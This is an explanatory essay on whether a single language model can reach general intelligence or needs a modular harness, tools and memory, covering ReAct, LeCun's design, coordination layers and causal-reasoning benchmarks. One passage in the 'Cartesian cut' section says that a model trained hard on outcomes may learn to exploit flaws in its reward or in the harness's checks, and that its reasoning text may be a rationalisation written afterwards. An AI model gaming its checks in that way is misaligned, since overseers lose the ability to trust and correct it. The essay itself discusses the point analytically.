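# Large language models as components of modular agents, and whether one model is enough for general intelligence

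## What is a language model by itself, and what turns it into an agent?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Most widely used models are trained further to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools, and many also take in images and sound. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by observing, choosing an action and reacting to the result. Engineers now commonly build agents by wrapping a language model in software that runs its searches, executes its code, keeps its records and returns the results to it. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which find and fix bugs across whole software projects, work this way.

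Some researchers expect general intelligence, the ability to do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can routinely do, to come from one large trained model. Others expect it to come from a system that combines a language model with tools, memory, sensors, other models and people. Judging between these views requires knowing which abilities belong to the model and which come from the rest of the system. Part of the disagreement is also about what "one model is enough" means.

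### The model alone

Inside a language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

$$p_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the text so far. A small program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the output is complete. This program usually counts as part of the model. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a window of a million tokens for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection.

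The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so nothing carries over from one call to the next. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog post that assembles an agent from scratch, demonstrates this. The author told a small model that his shirt was blue, then asked it what colour his shirt was. The model replied that it had no way of knowing. His program had sent only the newest message each time, so the request with the question didn't include the earlier message about the shirt. Once he changed the program to resend the whole conversation with every request, the same model answered correctly.

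This description still mostly fits "reasoning" models. They write out intermediate steps before the answer, and the answer depends on those steps, but the same process generates both as text. A model alone can therefore carry out a long chain of inference, but it can't look anything up, and its output has no effect on the world unless something else acts on it.

### Adding the parts

The first addition is a loop. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write it in three short equations (with the index for the individual agent left out here):

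$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, \alpha_t, o_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which initially contains only the task. The decision function $\pi$ turns the history into an action $\alpha_t$, and the environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$. Then $f$ adds the action and observation to the history, shortening it if it no longer fits in the context window, and the cycle repeats. The language model is used only in $\pi$.

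To do more than produce text, the system needs tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a thermostat. The surrounding program puts a description of each tool into the context window, giving its name, purpose and arguments. The model calls a tool by outputting its name and arguments as text in an agreed format. The program recognises the format, runs the tool, and puts the result into the window for the next call to the model. In the Educated Guesswork example, the "thermometer" was a line of code that always returned 25, and the model, which had no other access to the room, reported 25 degrees. When nobody had named a room, the model filled in "living room" as the location in some runs and asked which room the user meant in others.

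Long tasks outgrow the context window, so builders add outside memory, which consists of records that the software saves and later adds back to the model's input. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) treats updating this memory as a separate step of the loop, based on the new observation, the system's previous reasoning and the feedback on its last action. The records can hold procedures as well as facts. *EvoTER* (2026) describes an agent for physical tasks whose model stays frozen while its library of written skills grows. Each skill specifies when it applies, how to call the tools and how to recover if something fails. Revising the library changes what the agent does without changing the model or the tools. A system can therefore learn from experience even if its model does not, a distinction easily lost in arguments about whether language models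 can learn on the job.

Sensors supply the observations. In the account by Arunkumar and colleagues, the agent never receives the full state of its environment, only what a perception function extracts from it: screenshots for a web-browsing agent, speech for a voice assistant, video or three-dimensional point clouds for a robot. For a coding agent, the "sensor" may be just the text that a terminal prints.

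Finally, the loop needs a stopping rule. The simplest is to stop when the model returns text with no tool call. That rule isn't safe by itself, because a model can repeat the same fruitless step indefinitely, so builders also limit how long the loop can run. In *EvoTER*, an episode ends when the agent completes the task, fails beyond recovery, or reaches its limit on tool calls.

The usual name for all this surrounding software is the harness, or scaffold. OpenAI uses the term for its own coding agent: OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the harness as the core loop and execution logic beneath every Codex product. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as a pair, model plus harness, and divide the harness into six parts:

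- an observation interface, which turns raw signals such as logs, web pages and screenshots into something the model can read;
- a context manager, which selects what enters the window, when, and in what form;
- a control loop, which schedules steps, retries and stopping;
- an action interface, which maps the model's output to operations that a computer can execute;
- a store for state and artifacts, such as plans, checkpoints and generated files;
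- a layer for verification and governance, which runs tests, enforces permissions and can undo or block an action.

One piece of code may do several of these jobs. A basic version is small. The Educated Guesswork program has fewer than 350 lines, though it lacks proper error handling and does hardly any of the last job on the list.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an agent what percentage a pump manufacturer's revenue grew by between 2024 and 2025. The agent has a web search tool and a calculator.

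| Step | What enters the history | What did the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question, together with descriptions of the two tools | The user wrote the question; the harness assembled the context |
| 2 | A request to search for the company's annual revenue in 2024 and 2025 | The model |
| 3 | An extract from the annual report: revenue of 412.6 million in 2025 and 371.9 million in 2024 | The search tool found it; the harness sent the query and recorded the result |
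| 4 | A request to compute (412.6 − 371.9) / 371.9 | The model chose the formula and copied in the figures |
| 5 | The number 0.1094 | The calculator computed it; the harness recorded it |
| 6 | A sentence reporting growth of about 10.9 percent | The model wrote it; the harness found no tool call and stopped |

The harness called the model three times and sent the whole history each time. In the notation above, the search request is $\alpha_0$, the extract is $o_0$, and $h_1$ is the original task with both appended.

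The calculator mainly makes the division somewhat more reliable, since a current model could do it in its own reasoning. Search, by contrast, can supply information the model lacks. If the annual report came out after the model's training ended, the figures are in neither the weights nor the context window, and the model can't work them out by reasoning.

Errors can enter at different places too. The model might copy operating profit instead of revenue at step 4, and the calculator would then return a precise but wrong answer. The search tool can also fail, for example if its index lacks the annual report. Beam's developers had this problem when they prepared search tasks for training, and they discarded some questions because the pages needed to answer them were missing from their search provider's index.

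### What "a single model suffices" can mean

On the strictest reading, the claim is about the model alone: one set of weights, given the task as input, produces the result with no tools and no outside memory. Kim and colleagues offer a way to say when this reading fails. They count a task as "agentic" when

$$\frac{V_{\text{loop}} - V_{\text{single}}}{V_{\text{loop}}} > \delta$$

Here $V_{\text{loop}}$ is the best expected success of any policy that can interact with its environment step by step, $V_{\text{single}}$ is the best that any function can achieve by answering from the input in a single pass, and $\delta$ is a threshold that depends on the task. If interaction could reach 80 percent success and one-shot answering only 20 percent, the ratio would be 0.75. In practice, they note, the label depends on what models can currently do, and a task that needs many steps today may later need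 only a single pass. That seems right for software repair but not for the revenue question, where the model lacks a fact and improving the model would not close the gap.

A weaker claim is that one model in a loop with tools is enough. The alternative is a multi-agent system, in which several agents each have their own context window and exchange messages. Kim and colleagues classify a system as single-agent when one model instance does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop, even if it calls tools or criticises its own drafts. In their experiments, extra agents helped a great deal on some tasks and made results worse on others, so whether one agent is enough probably depends on the task.

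People also use the phrase to make a claim about breadth, that one general model can replace a set of specialised ones, such as a planner, a translator, a programmer and a component that reads documents. Beam is an interesting case because its developers did train specialists along the way. Starting from the same partly trained model, they produced one version for coding, mathematics and computer use and another for following instructions, accuracy and safe conduct. They then used both as teachers to train the single model that users get, a procedure called distillation.

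Whether a model needs a harness and whether one model can replace many are separate questions, and keeping them apart resolves some apparent contradictions. For example, Guo and colleagues write in their survey that the foundation model is necessary for an agent but not sufficient, which seems to count against the single model. A page later they explain the success of language models by their combining capabilities "that previously required separate modules or task-specific policies," which seems to count in its favour. The first statement is about a model with no harness and the second is about one model replacing many, so both can be true, and I think there is little doubt that both are.

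The same confusion can lead two people to argue past each other. Suppose a model in a harness writes code, searches the web and fills in spreadsheets. One person might conclude that a single model is enough for general intelligence, while another concludes that it isn't, because the model did none of this without the harness. They agree on the facts. To have a real disagreement, they need to address the same question, such as how much the harness contributes to the success, or whether general intelligence requires an architecture in which the language model is only one module. They also need to agree on whether outside aids count, and definitions of general intelligence differ on this.

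### Mixture of experts is still one model

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, a confusing name because it sounds like a committee of separate models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, explains that a single network contains many "expert" subnetworks, and a router inside it picks a few of them for each token. The computation per token therefore depends on the few experts picked, while the memory requirement depends on all of them, because every expert has to be available.

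Beam has 501.3 billion weights, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. In each of 49 of its 52 layers, the router selects eight of 256 experts for each token, so a single sentence passes through many different combinations. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a smaller model with the same general design, which has 229.9 billion weights and 9.8 billion active. Developers train the router and the experts together as one network. The experts don't have separate conversations or goals, and none could be used as a chatbot on its own. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore a single model for the purposes of the three readings above.

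### From MRKL and ReAct to trained tool use

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) used the same words for an early design that really was modular. It proposed a router that sends each request to one of several "experts", which could be a large language model, a smaller specialised one, a calculator or a database. The team, at AI21 Labs, trained its neural experts independently and could add a new one without affecting the others. They argued that a language model alone lacks current information and access to private data, and reasons unreliably.

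The MRKL paper used arithmetic as its test case. GPT-3, a leading model of the time, added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only 25.5 percent of four-digit additions right and 9.3 percent of five-digit ones. The MRKL system used its language model only to extract the numbers and the operation, then passed them to a calculator. After training on single-digit problems, it got additions of up to nine digits right. The extraction step could still fail, and a version trained on numerals scored only 15.6 percent when the test problems spelled the numbers out as words. Long addition is no longer a serious obstacle for models, but the points about current and private information still hold because they never depended on the model's ability.

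MRKL's router sent requests to modules. The now familiar loop owes more to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which let a model alternate between written thoughts and actions. A thought only adds to the context for later steps and changes nothing outside it. *ReAct* gave a frozen model, PaLM-540B, a handful of worked examples and three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a phrase within it, and finish with an answer. It capped the loop at seven steps for one set of questions and five for another.

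ReAct's results were mixed. It scored 60.9 percent on fact checking, against 56.3 for reasoning without actions, but only 27.4 against 29.4 on questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages. The researchers read 200 of the attempts to see why. Invented facts accounted for 56 percent of the failures of pure reasoning and none of ReAct's, but ReAct made more reasoning errors, often by repeating its earlier steps. The best scores came from combining the two methods, switching to the other when one was failing.

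ReAct did much better on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, where it beat systems trained specifically for the game by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced this success experimentally to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, and found that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. These findings weaken the claim that interleaving thoughts with actions made the model a better planner, but not the case for the loop itself, since an agent still needs some way to receive observations and respond to them.

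In a side experiment in the original paper, Yao and colleagues trained smaller models on 3,000 successful ReAct attempts. The 8-billion-weight version then outperformed every prompting method they had tried on a model nearly eight times its size. Developers have since taught tool use through training rather than prompts on a far larger scale. *MidTool* (2026) introduces tool use before the final training stages, with a corpus of 20.3 billion tokens that teaches a model to recognise what a tool is for, fill in its arguments and chain calls together. Beam's developers ran more than 100 million practice attempts in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. Their tasks for general tool use covered 1,107 tools.

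Some of the resulting skill appears to be general. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a part of its main reinforcement learning run that included no search or browsing tasks. Practice at mathematics and programming had apparently helped.

Training can even teach a model to do a tool's work itself. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) starts with a model that calls an external program to process images, then gradually replaces the program's output with the model's own simulation of it, rewarding the model when the simulation matches the real output. By the end, the model works without the program. The line between model and tool therefore depends partly on how developers chose to train the model, at least for tools that transform information already in the context window. A model can't learn to replace a search engine in the same way, because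 the search engine supplies information the model doesn't have, such as this morning's news.

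## Which designs make the language model one part among several?

The idea of building a mind from limited parts is much older than language models. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described thinking as the joint work of many small "agents", each so simple that it needs no intelligence. One of his examples is a child stacking blocks into a tower. An agent called Builder does nothing but switch on three others, Begin, Add and End, and Add relies on still simpler ones that find a block, grasp it and put it down. None of these agents has a concept of a tower, and the ability to build one comes from how they are connected.

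Cognitive architectures turned ideas of this kind into software. In Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described in 1987, a working memory holds symbols that describe the current situation, and a long-term memory holds rules for what to do in different kinds of situations. On each cycle the program finds the rules that match, uses them to propose and compare possible steps, and takes one. Programmers had to write most of the rules, so such systems worked well only in domains someone had prepared.

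*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), by Theodore Sumers and colleagues, describes language-model agents in terms taken from older cognitive architectures. Its framework, CoALA, gives an agent a working memory for the current task and long-term memories for past events, facts and skills. The agent can act externally, such as by calling a tool, or internally, by reasoning, retrieving from long-term memory or writing to it. A decision cycle proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. The language model replaces the handwritten rules of the older architectures, since it can suggest a sensible next step in situations nobody prepared for. The architecture supplies what the model lacks, which is lasting memory and a set procedure for choosing among its own suggestions.

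*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) points out that CoALA sorts existing agents into categories but leaves open how to design a new one, and proposes borrowing designs from psychology. One of its examples, the Modular Agentic Planner, has six modules loosely based on the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning. Five of them split a task into subgoals, propose actions, check the actions for errors, predict the resulting state and evaluate it, while the sixth coordinates the others. Each module is a language model with its own instructions, so the design adds organisation but no other kind of component.

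Liu and colleagues also define a module formally. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all texts up to some maximum length, a module is a function

$$f : \mathcal{L} \to \Delta(\mathcal{L})$$

from a text to a probability distribution over texts. An agent is a graph of such functions, with arrows showing whose output feeds whom. Tools fit the definition too, because their results have to become text before a language model can use them. The modules therefore have nothing but text to exchange. Much of the disagreement between the designs below is about whether that is enough.

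### A language model among other components

Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, argues that improving language models step by step won't produce an AI with the full range of human abilities, at least with any realistic amount of computing power. But he thinks they could plausibly be a significant component of one. He describes a language model as competent at a very broad range of tasks but unable to extend that range in an open-ended way, because it is limited to tasks that people have already given examples of on the internet. He calls this "closed-scope" AI. Users can easily mistake it for general intelligence because its scope is wider than any one person's.

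Goertzel distinguishes language-model systems from larger systems that include a language model. A chatbot that calls the calculation engine Wolfram Alpha is still a language-model system, as long as the language model does most of the coordinating and is what the user mainly deals with. A system falls outside this category if the language model neither coordinates the other parts nor contributes most of the intelligence, or if the architecture changes radically, for example because the network is trained jointly with a large knowledge graph. By this test, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are language-model systems, however many tools they have.

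His evidence came from the models of mid-2023, which learned mostly by predicting existing text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that aren't already on the internet. This weakens the argument for a closed scope, but other components might still provide the same abilities with less computation.

A more specific forecast followed the appearance of Mamba, a type of network block that is good at long-term memorisation, where the Transformer block behind most language models is better at handling the details of what is currently in front of it. The forecast was that general intelligence, in the sense of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, needs three kinds of ingredient:

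- about five core types of network block, including the Transformer, Mamba's type and probably one for graphs;
- a few dozen classical algorithms, such as search, to direct the networks;
- one or two dozen key tools, such as a physics simulator, a symbolic algebra engine and a theorem prover.

Such a system was forecast to be suboptimal but within a factor of ten of the best possible computing efficiency. The language model's main weakness here is that some jobs take it orders of magnitude more computation than they would take a specialised simulator. The opposing view is that someone will invent a new architecture that outperforms and replaces all the current ones. The first ingredient, a network that mixes several types of block trained together, is still one model for the same reason that a mixture of experts is, so only the algorithms and tools make the system composite.

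### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published a design in 2022 in which no module is a language model. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, has six modules:

- **Perception** turns signals from sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- **The world model** fills in what perception missed and predicts future states, including the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
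- **The cost module** computes a number for how undesirable a state is. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is built in and never changes. The other, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.
- **Short-term memory** stores past, present and predicted states together with their costs, which gives the critic something to learn from.
- **The actor** proposes actions and searches for the series with the lowest total cost.
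- **The configurator** prepares the other modules for the task at hand, for example by directing perception to relevant objects or changing the weight of different costs.

To plan, the actor solves

$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $W$ the world model and $C$ the cost. It carries out the first action or first few, observes what happens and plans again. This is expensive, so the design also has a fast mode in which the actor goes straight from the perceived state to an action. The system can train the fast mode on the results of slow planning, much as a person's deliberate skill becomes habit.

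LeCun's proposal is probably the clearest example of a modular design that can be trained end to end. Its modules exchange vectors of numbers rather than text, and each module is differentiable, meaning that the system can compute how a small change in the module's output would affect the cost. This signal can travel back from the cost through the world model to the actor and perception modules, so most of the system can learn together. MRKL's separately trained experts had no such connection.

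According to LeCun, a language model lacks a world model it can use to test actions before taking them. He would train a world model mainly on video and other sensory data, by having it predict an abstract representation of what comes next. The representation can leave out unpredictable detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The configurator is the least developed part of the design. The 2022 paper leaves open how it would learn to break a complex task into subgoals, which is a large part of what people mean by planning.

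LeCun has not softened his view since. In 2025 he told Newsweek that current AI systems are "all forms of System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking, and told the Financial Times that language models are a dead end for superintelligence (both quoted in Chang, 2026, *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*). V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta (2025), implements part of his design. Researchers used it to predict the effects of actions and plan simple movements of a robot arm. This supports the world-model part of the design but is little evidence for the whole, because showing that the configurator can do its job would take a working combination of all six modules.

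### The Cartesian cut

LeCun's criticism concerns what language models learn, while *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) starts with the question of where control resides in an agent. Control here means choosing actions, managing memory, deciding when to stop and recovering from errors. The paper calls the boundary between the learned model and the engineered harness the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division of mind from body. The name refers to a software design and implies no claim about minds.

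Brains have no such boundary. Even a bacterium uses feedback to swim up a chemical gradient, and nervous systems added layers of control over older ones. Circuits in the spinal cord keep posture stable within fractions of a second, while slower systems choose between competing actions. Prediction evolved because it improved this regulation. Developers build language-model agents in the opposite order, first training a predictor on records of human activity and then adding control around it.

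Using a language model as one part of an agent works as well as it does because the model learns from records written by people who were themselves pursuing goals and adjusting their actions to the results. Code, manuals and discussions contain solutions and corrected mistakes that would take a great deal of trial and error to rediscover. Separating the model from the rest of the agent also lets developers log everything that passes between the two, restrict the tools, run code in a sandbox and check a result before acting on it.

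The drawback is that all information relevant to control has to pass through a narrow channel of symbols. Suppose a harness stops an agent after twenty tool calls. The model can't adjust its plan to the calls it has left unless the harness writes that number into the context window. The harness also lacks information about the model. The model's internal state may differ between a confident choice and a near tie, but if it outputs the same tool call in both cases, the harness can't detect the difference. In a brain, signals about arousal, bodily state and errors in movement are continuously available to the systems that choose actions. An agent's designers, by contrast, have to know in advance which variables matter and build a way to express each one in text.

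According to the paper, several familiar problems follow from this. Small changes in prompt wording, tool descriptions or memory format can change an agent's behaviour considerably, even when the task is the same. A model may also look less capable than it is until someone fixes the software around it, which makes risk hard to evaluate in advance. The text that passes between the model and that software can look like a full record of the model's reasoning when it is partly a rationalisation produced afterwards. A model that learned from other people's records may describe a procedure fluently but judge poorly whether it can carry it out with the tools it has.

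How much the channel loses must depend on the task. A programmer's terminal already works in text, so a coding agent loses relatively little. Catching a falling cup requires rapid, continuous feedback, and a loop that stops to write a sentence before each movement would be far too slow. The argument is therefore much stronger for robots than for office work.

The paper sets out three paths, which differ in where they put control.

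In **bounded services**, the AI plans, forecasts or checks, and people and institutions decide what to do. Examples are Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world and estimates its own uncertainty without pursuing goals in it. However, a system that cannot act can still do harm through bad or manipulative advice, and people who get used to following its recommendations may stop checking them.

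**Cartesian agents**, the current standard, split control between a learned model and engineered software. They gain abilities quickly because developers can add tools one by one, but they are sensitive to the details of the software, and their errors can accumulate over long tasks.

**Integrated agents** learn most of the control themselves, including when to seek information, update memory or stop. Examples include LeCun's architecture, game-playing systems such as MuZero, and models that turn camera images directly into robot movements. Integrated agents could be more robust where feedback is rich, but the necessary data is expensive to collect, and outsiders have fewer points at which to inspect or block what the system does. As of 2026, they were much less widely deployed than Cartesian agents.

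The paper predicts that control will gradually move into the learned part unless someone deliberately prevents it. When developers reward a model for the outcome of a long series of tool calls, the model learns for itself how to choose tools, when to retry and when to stop, so the harness no longer needs rules for these decisions. The code may still separate the model from the harness, inside a product that the developer sells as one agent. Beam's reinforcement learning on tool use fits this prediction. The shift weakens oversight, because a model trained hard on outcomes is under less pressure to act in ways people recognise, and may learn to exploit flaws in the reward or in the harness's checks.

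### The coordination-layer claim

Chang predicts nearly the opposite. He accepts LeCun's description of language models as System 1 but rejects the remedy. He thinks the models already hold the necessary patterns but lack a layer of slower, deliberate control, which no amount of further training will supply. His proposed layer has four levels. It selects the relevant patterns, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, keeps a record of commitments that it can roll back, and governs when a group of agents should agree, revise or refuse to answer.

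For the first level he offers a formula for how strongly a context recruits a pattern:

$$S = \rho_d - d_r - \gamma \log k$$

Here $\rho_d$ is how strongly the context supports the pattern, $d_r$ is how unstable the result is under small changes, $k$ is the number of examples or other cues, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for using them. The model follows whichever pattern has the higher score. In one demonstration, the examples "7 − 4 = 11" and "5 − 2 = 7" led GPT-4 and three other models to answer 11 when asked for 8 − 3, because the examples had redefined the minus sign as addition. Chang says the theory describes such switches more than it predicts them.

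Chang's evidence for the checking level comes from arithmetic problems with false hints. GPT-5.1 adopted the hint in 11.4 percent of cases, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 never did. When an independent judge compared the model's reasoning with its answer and sent the answer back if they conflicted, GPT-5.1's rate fell to zero. It still accepted 88 percent of valid hints, but Chang doesn't report how many it accepted without the judge, so it is unclear how many valid hints the judge caused it to reject.

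The claim that could prove him wrong is about causal reasoning. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. An observational question is whether patients who take a drug recover more often. An interventional question is whether giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate. A counterfactual question is whether a particular patient, who took the drug and recovered, would have recovered without it. Answering the counterfactual question requires inferring what this patient was like from what happened, supposing the patient had not taken the drug, and working out the new result.

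Chang reports that on a benchmark called CausalT5k, leading models reject at least 96 percent of invalid claims at the observational level, but only 20 to 75 percent at the counterfactual level (a measure called "Safety"). He says the gap grows as models become more capable, and predicts that no system improved only by scaling or by reinforcement learning on reasoning, without an external coordination layer, will narrow it to within 10 points on CausalT5k or a comparable test.

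The benchmark's own paper gives a less dramatic picture. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, report overall accuracy, which also counts whether a model accepts valid claims:

| Model | Observational (%) | Counterfactual (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.0 | 54.5 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0 | 71.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0 | 59.5 | 35.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.0 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
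| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0 | 56.0 | 24.0 |

All five gaps are well above 10 points, but they don't grow steadily with capability. The widening that Chang describes depends on comparing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-5.2. Part of the gap between the two levels may come from their format, because observational questions have two possible answers while counterfactual ones have three, including "conditional" for cases that the facts don't settle. One counterfactual question asks whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, and the right answer is "conditional" because the outcome depends on too much else.

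The newest model Geng and colleagues tested was GPT-5.2, so the best evidence on later models comes from other tests. Recent reasoning models score well on CLadder, a widely used benchmark covering all three levels, but probably because they have learned patterns in how a program generates the questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models regularly exceed 90 percent. Their accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the questions no longer included the background conditions and the description of what causes what, which are needed to solve them. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong. On CounterBench, a separate counterfactual test, every leading model scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, close to guessing.

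The CounterBench result is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies its questions as ambiguous. The paper's own test, UniCo, has exact, computed answers at all three levels. With its question types weighted equally, GPT-5.4-mini scores 57.5 percent on numerical observational questions and 39.2 percent on counterfactual ones, a gap of 18 points. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on 66,603 examples raised its observational average from 34.7 to 63.3 percent and its counterfactual average from 17.0 to 43.5 percent, but the gap stayed at 18 to 20 points. This is some of the better evidence for Chang's prediction, although neither model is a leading one.

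Other work supports the claim but doesn't test it directly. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did 25 to 40 percent worse on counterfactual questions than on interventional ones. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a review of the wider problem, concludes that by early 2026 models had narrowed the interventional gap on familiar kinds of question but had not narrowed the counterfactual gap. In *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100 on open-ended "what if" questions, but the test has no observational questions to compare that score with.

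One result arguably does meet Chang's condition. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, used reinforcement learning on a model with 14 billion weights, which then averaged 93.5 percent on seven tasks from a benchmark called CaLM. OpenAI's o3 managed 55.4. Five of the seven tasks are counterfactual. Even if the model had scored 100 percent on the other two, its average on those five must be at least

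$$\frac{7 \times 93.5 - 2 \times 100}{5} = 90.9$$

percent. No observational score can exceed 100, so the gap can't be larger than about 9 points. The model had no coordination layer. However, Chen and colleagues generated their training questions by copying CaLM's own method, so the lesson of CLadder applies: the model may have learned the generator. When they reworded the questions, the two most successful training methods averaged 85.7 percent, which is too large a drop to ignore but far too good for pure memorisation of phrasing. Whether this refutes Chang depends on whether CaLM is "comparable" to CausalT5k, whose cases are stories with missing information and no calculation. His prediction doesn't say.

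Newer models have also improved at deciding when not to answer, which Chang assigns to his top level. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests agents that analyse data and should decline whenever the data cannot settle the question. All the models ran in the same simple harness, which lets them execute commands but has no judge or debate. On yes-or-no decisions, including whether to decline, GPT-5.5 passed 81.0 percent in the realistic exam and 69.0 percent in the hard one, while GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1 and 90.4 percent. These scores pool the causal levels and the agents had tools, so they don't measure Chang's gap, but they do show a better model making better judgements with the same coordination.

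Coordination also has limits. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way of auditing agents' reasoning, states that if all the evidence is observational, debate among any number of agents cannot justify a more precise interventional or counterfactual conclusion than that evidence and the stated assumptions allow. Agents can still help by bringing in new evidence or exposing a hidden assumption. A coordination layer could therefore stop a model from claiming too much, but getting a definite answer may require an experiment.

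### Modules inside one trained network

Most of these designs assume that a function such as planning or checking needs its own component. One objection is that training can produce specialised parts inside a single network without anyone designing them. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, argues that using language well and thinking well are separate abilities in people, which depend on different brain networks, and that AI systems probably need a similar division. The paper allows that this division could be built into the architecture or emerge during training.

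There is now direct evidence that some specialisation emerges within language models. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave 18 language models ordinary sentences and strings of meaningless words, and picked out the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. Disabling those units severely damaged performance on language tasks, whereas disabling randomly chosen units did not. They also looked for units specialised in reasoning and in understanding other people's thoughts, and found them in some models but not others.

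So training reliably produces a specialised part for language and, less reliably, parts for other kinds of thinking. This is far from showing that a language model contains LeCun's six modules, because a group of units that a task depends on need not work as a separate planner with its own inputs and outputs. But it is evidence against the assumption that a network trained as one piece has no specialised parts.

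Training can also supply some of what Chang expects only from outside the model. Dai and colleagues trained their models only on causal questions, but the models' written reasoning also became more faithful on medical, legal and tabular problems, by 20.2 percent on average. Chang's second level is supposed to enforce this agreement between reasoning and answer. His broad claim that training merely produces more fluent rationalisation therefore looks too strong.

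Even if a network can learn to check itself, it matters whether the check is inside the network or outside it. A checker is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the model it checks, and one that learned from the same data, in the same weights, is likely to make many of the same mistakes. The location matters even more for permissions. If the harness has no access to a company's payment system, the agent can't send money, whatever text the model produces. Training the model not to send money protects the company only as well as the training worked, and nobody can test the model in every situation it will meet.

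## What do tools and outside memory add that a model lacks?

How much a model needs from outside depends first on what it can work out by itself. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time, memory or parallel work they require, provides part of the answer.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer, the design behind most language models, sends its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, but only after the previous layer has finished. Beam has 52 layers, so it runs 52 sequential steps before producing a token, whether the question is ten words long or a hundred thousand.

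Some problems can't be solved in a fixed number of rounds. Suppose five different cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of swaps, such as first and fourth, then second and third. The final order depends on every swap and on their sequence. Merging neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merging those in pairs, and so on, handles 1,024 swaps in ten rounds instead of 1,024. But longer lists still need more rounds, while the number of layers in the model stays the same.

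William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this intuition. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they showed that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems expressible in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which means statements built from phrases such as "for every position in the text", "for some position" and "for most positions". The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, as they do in practice. Complexity theorists expect the cups problem to lie outside this class. If they are right, such a model will fail as the lists grow, though it can still get short lists right.

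Writing out intermediate steps changes the situation, because every token the model writes becomes input for another pass. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap never has to do more than one easy update at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of intermediate tokens the model may write. Then, leaving out some technical conditions,

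$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

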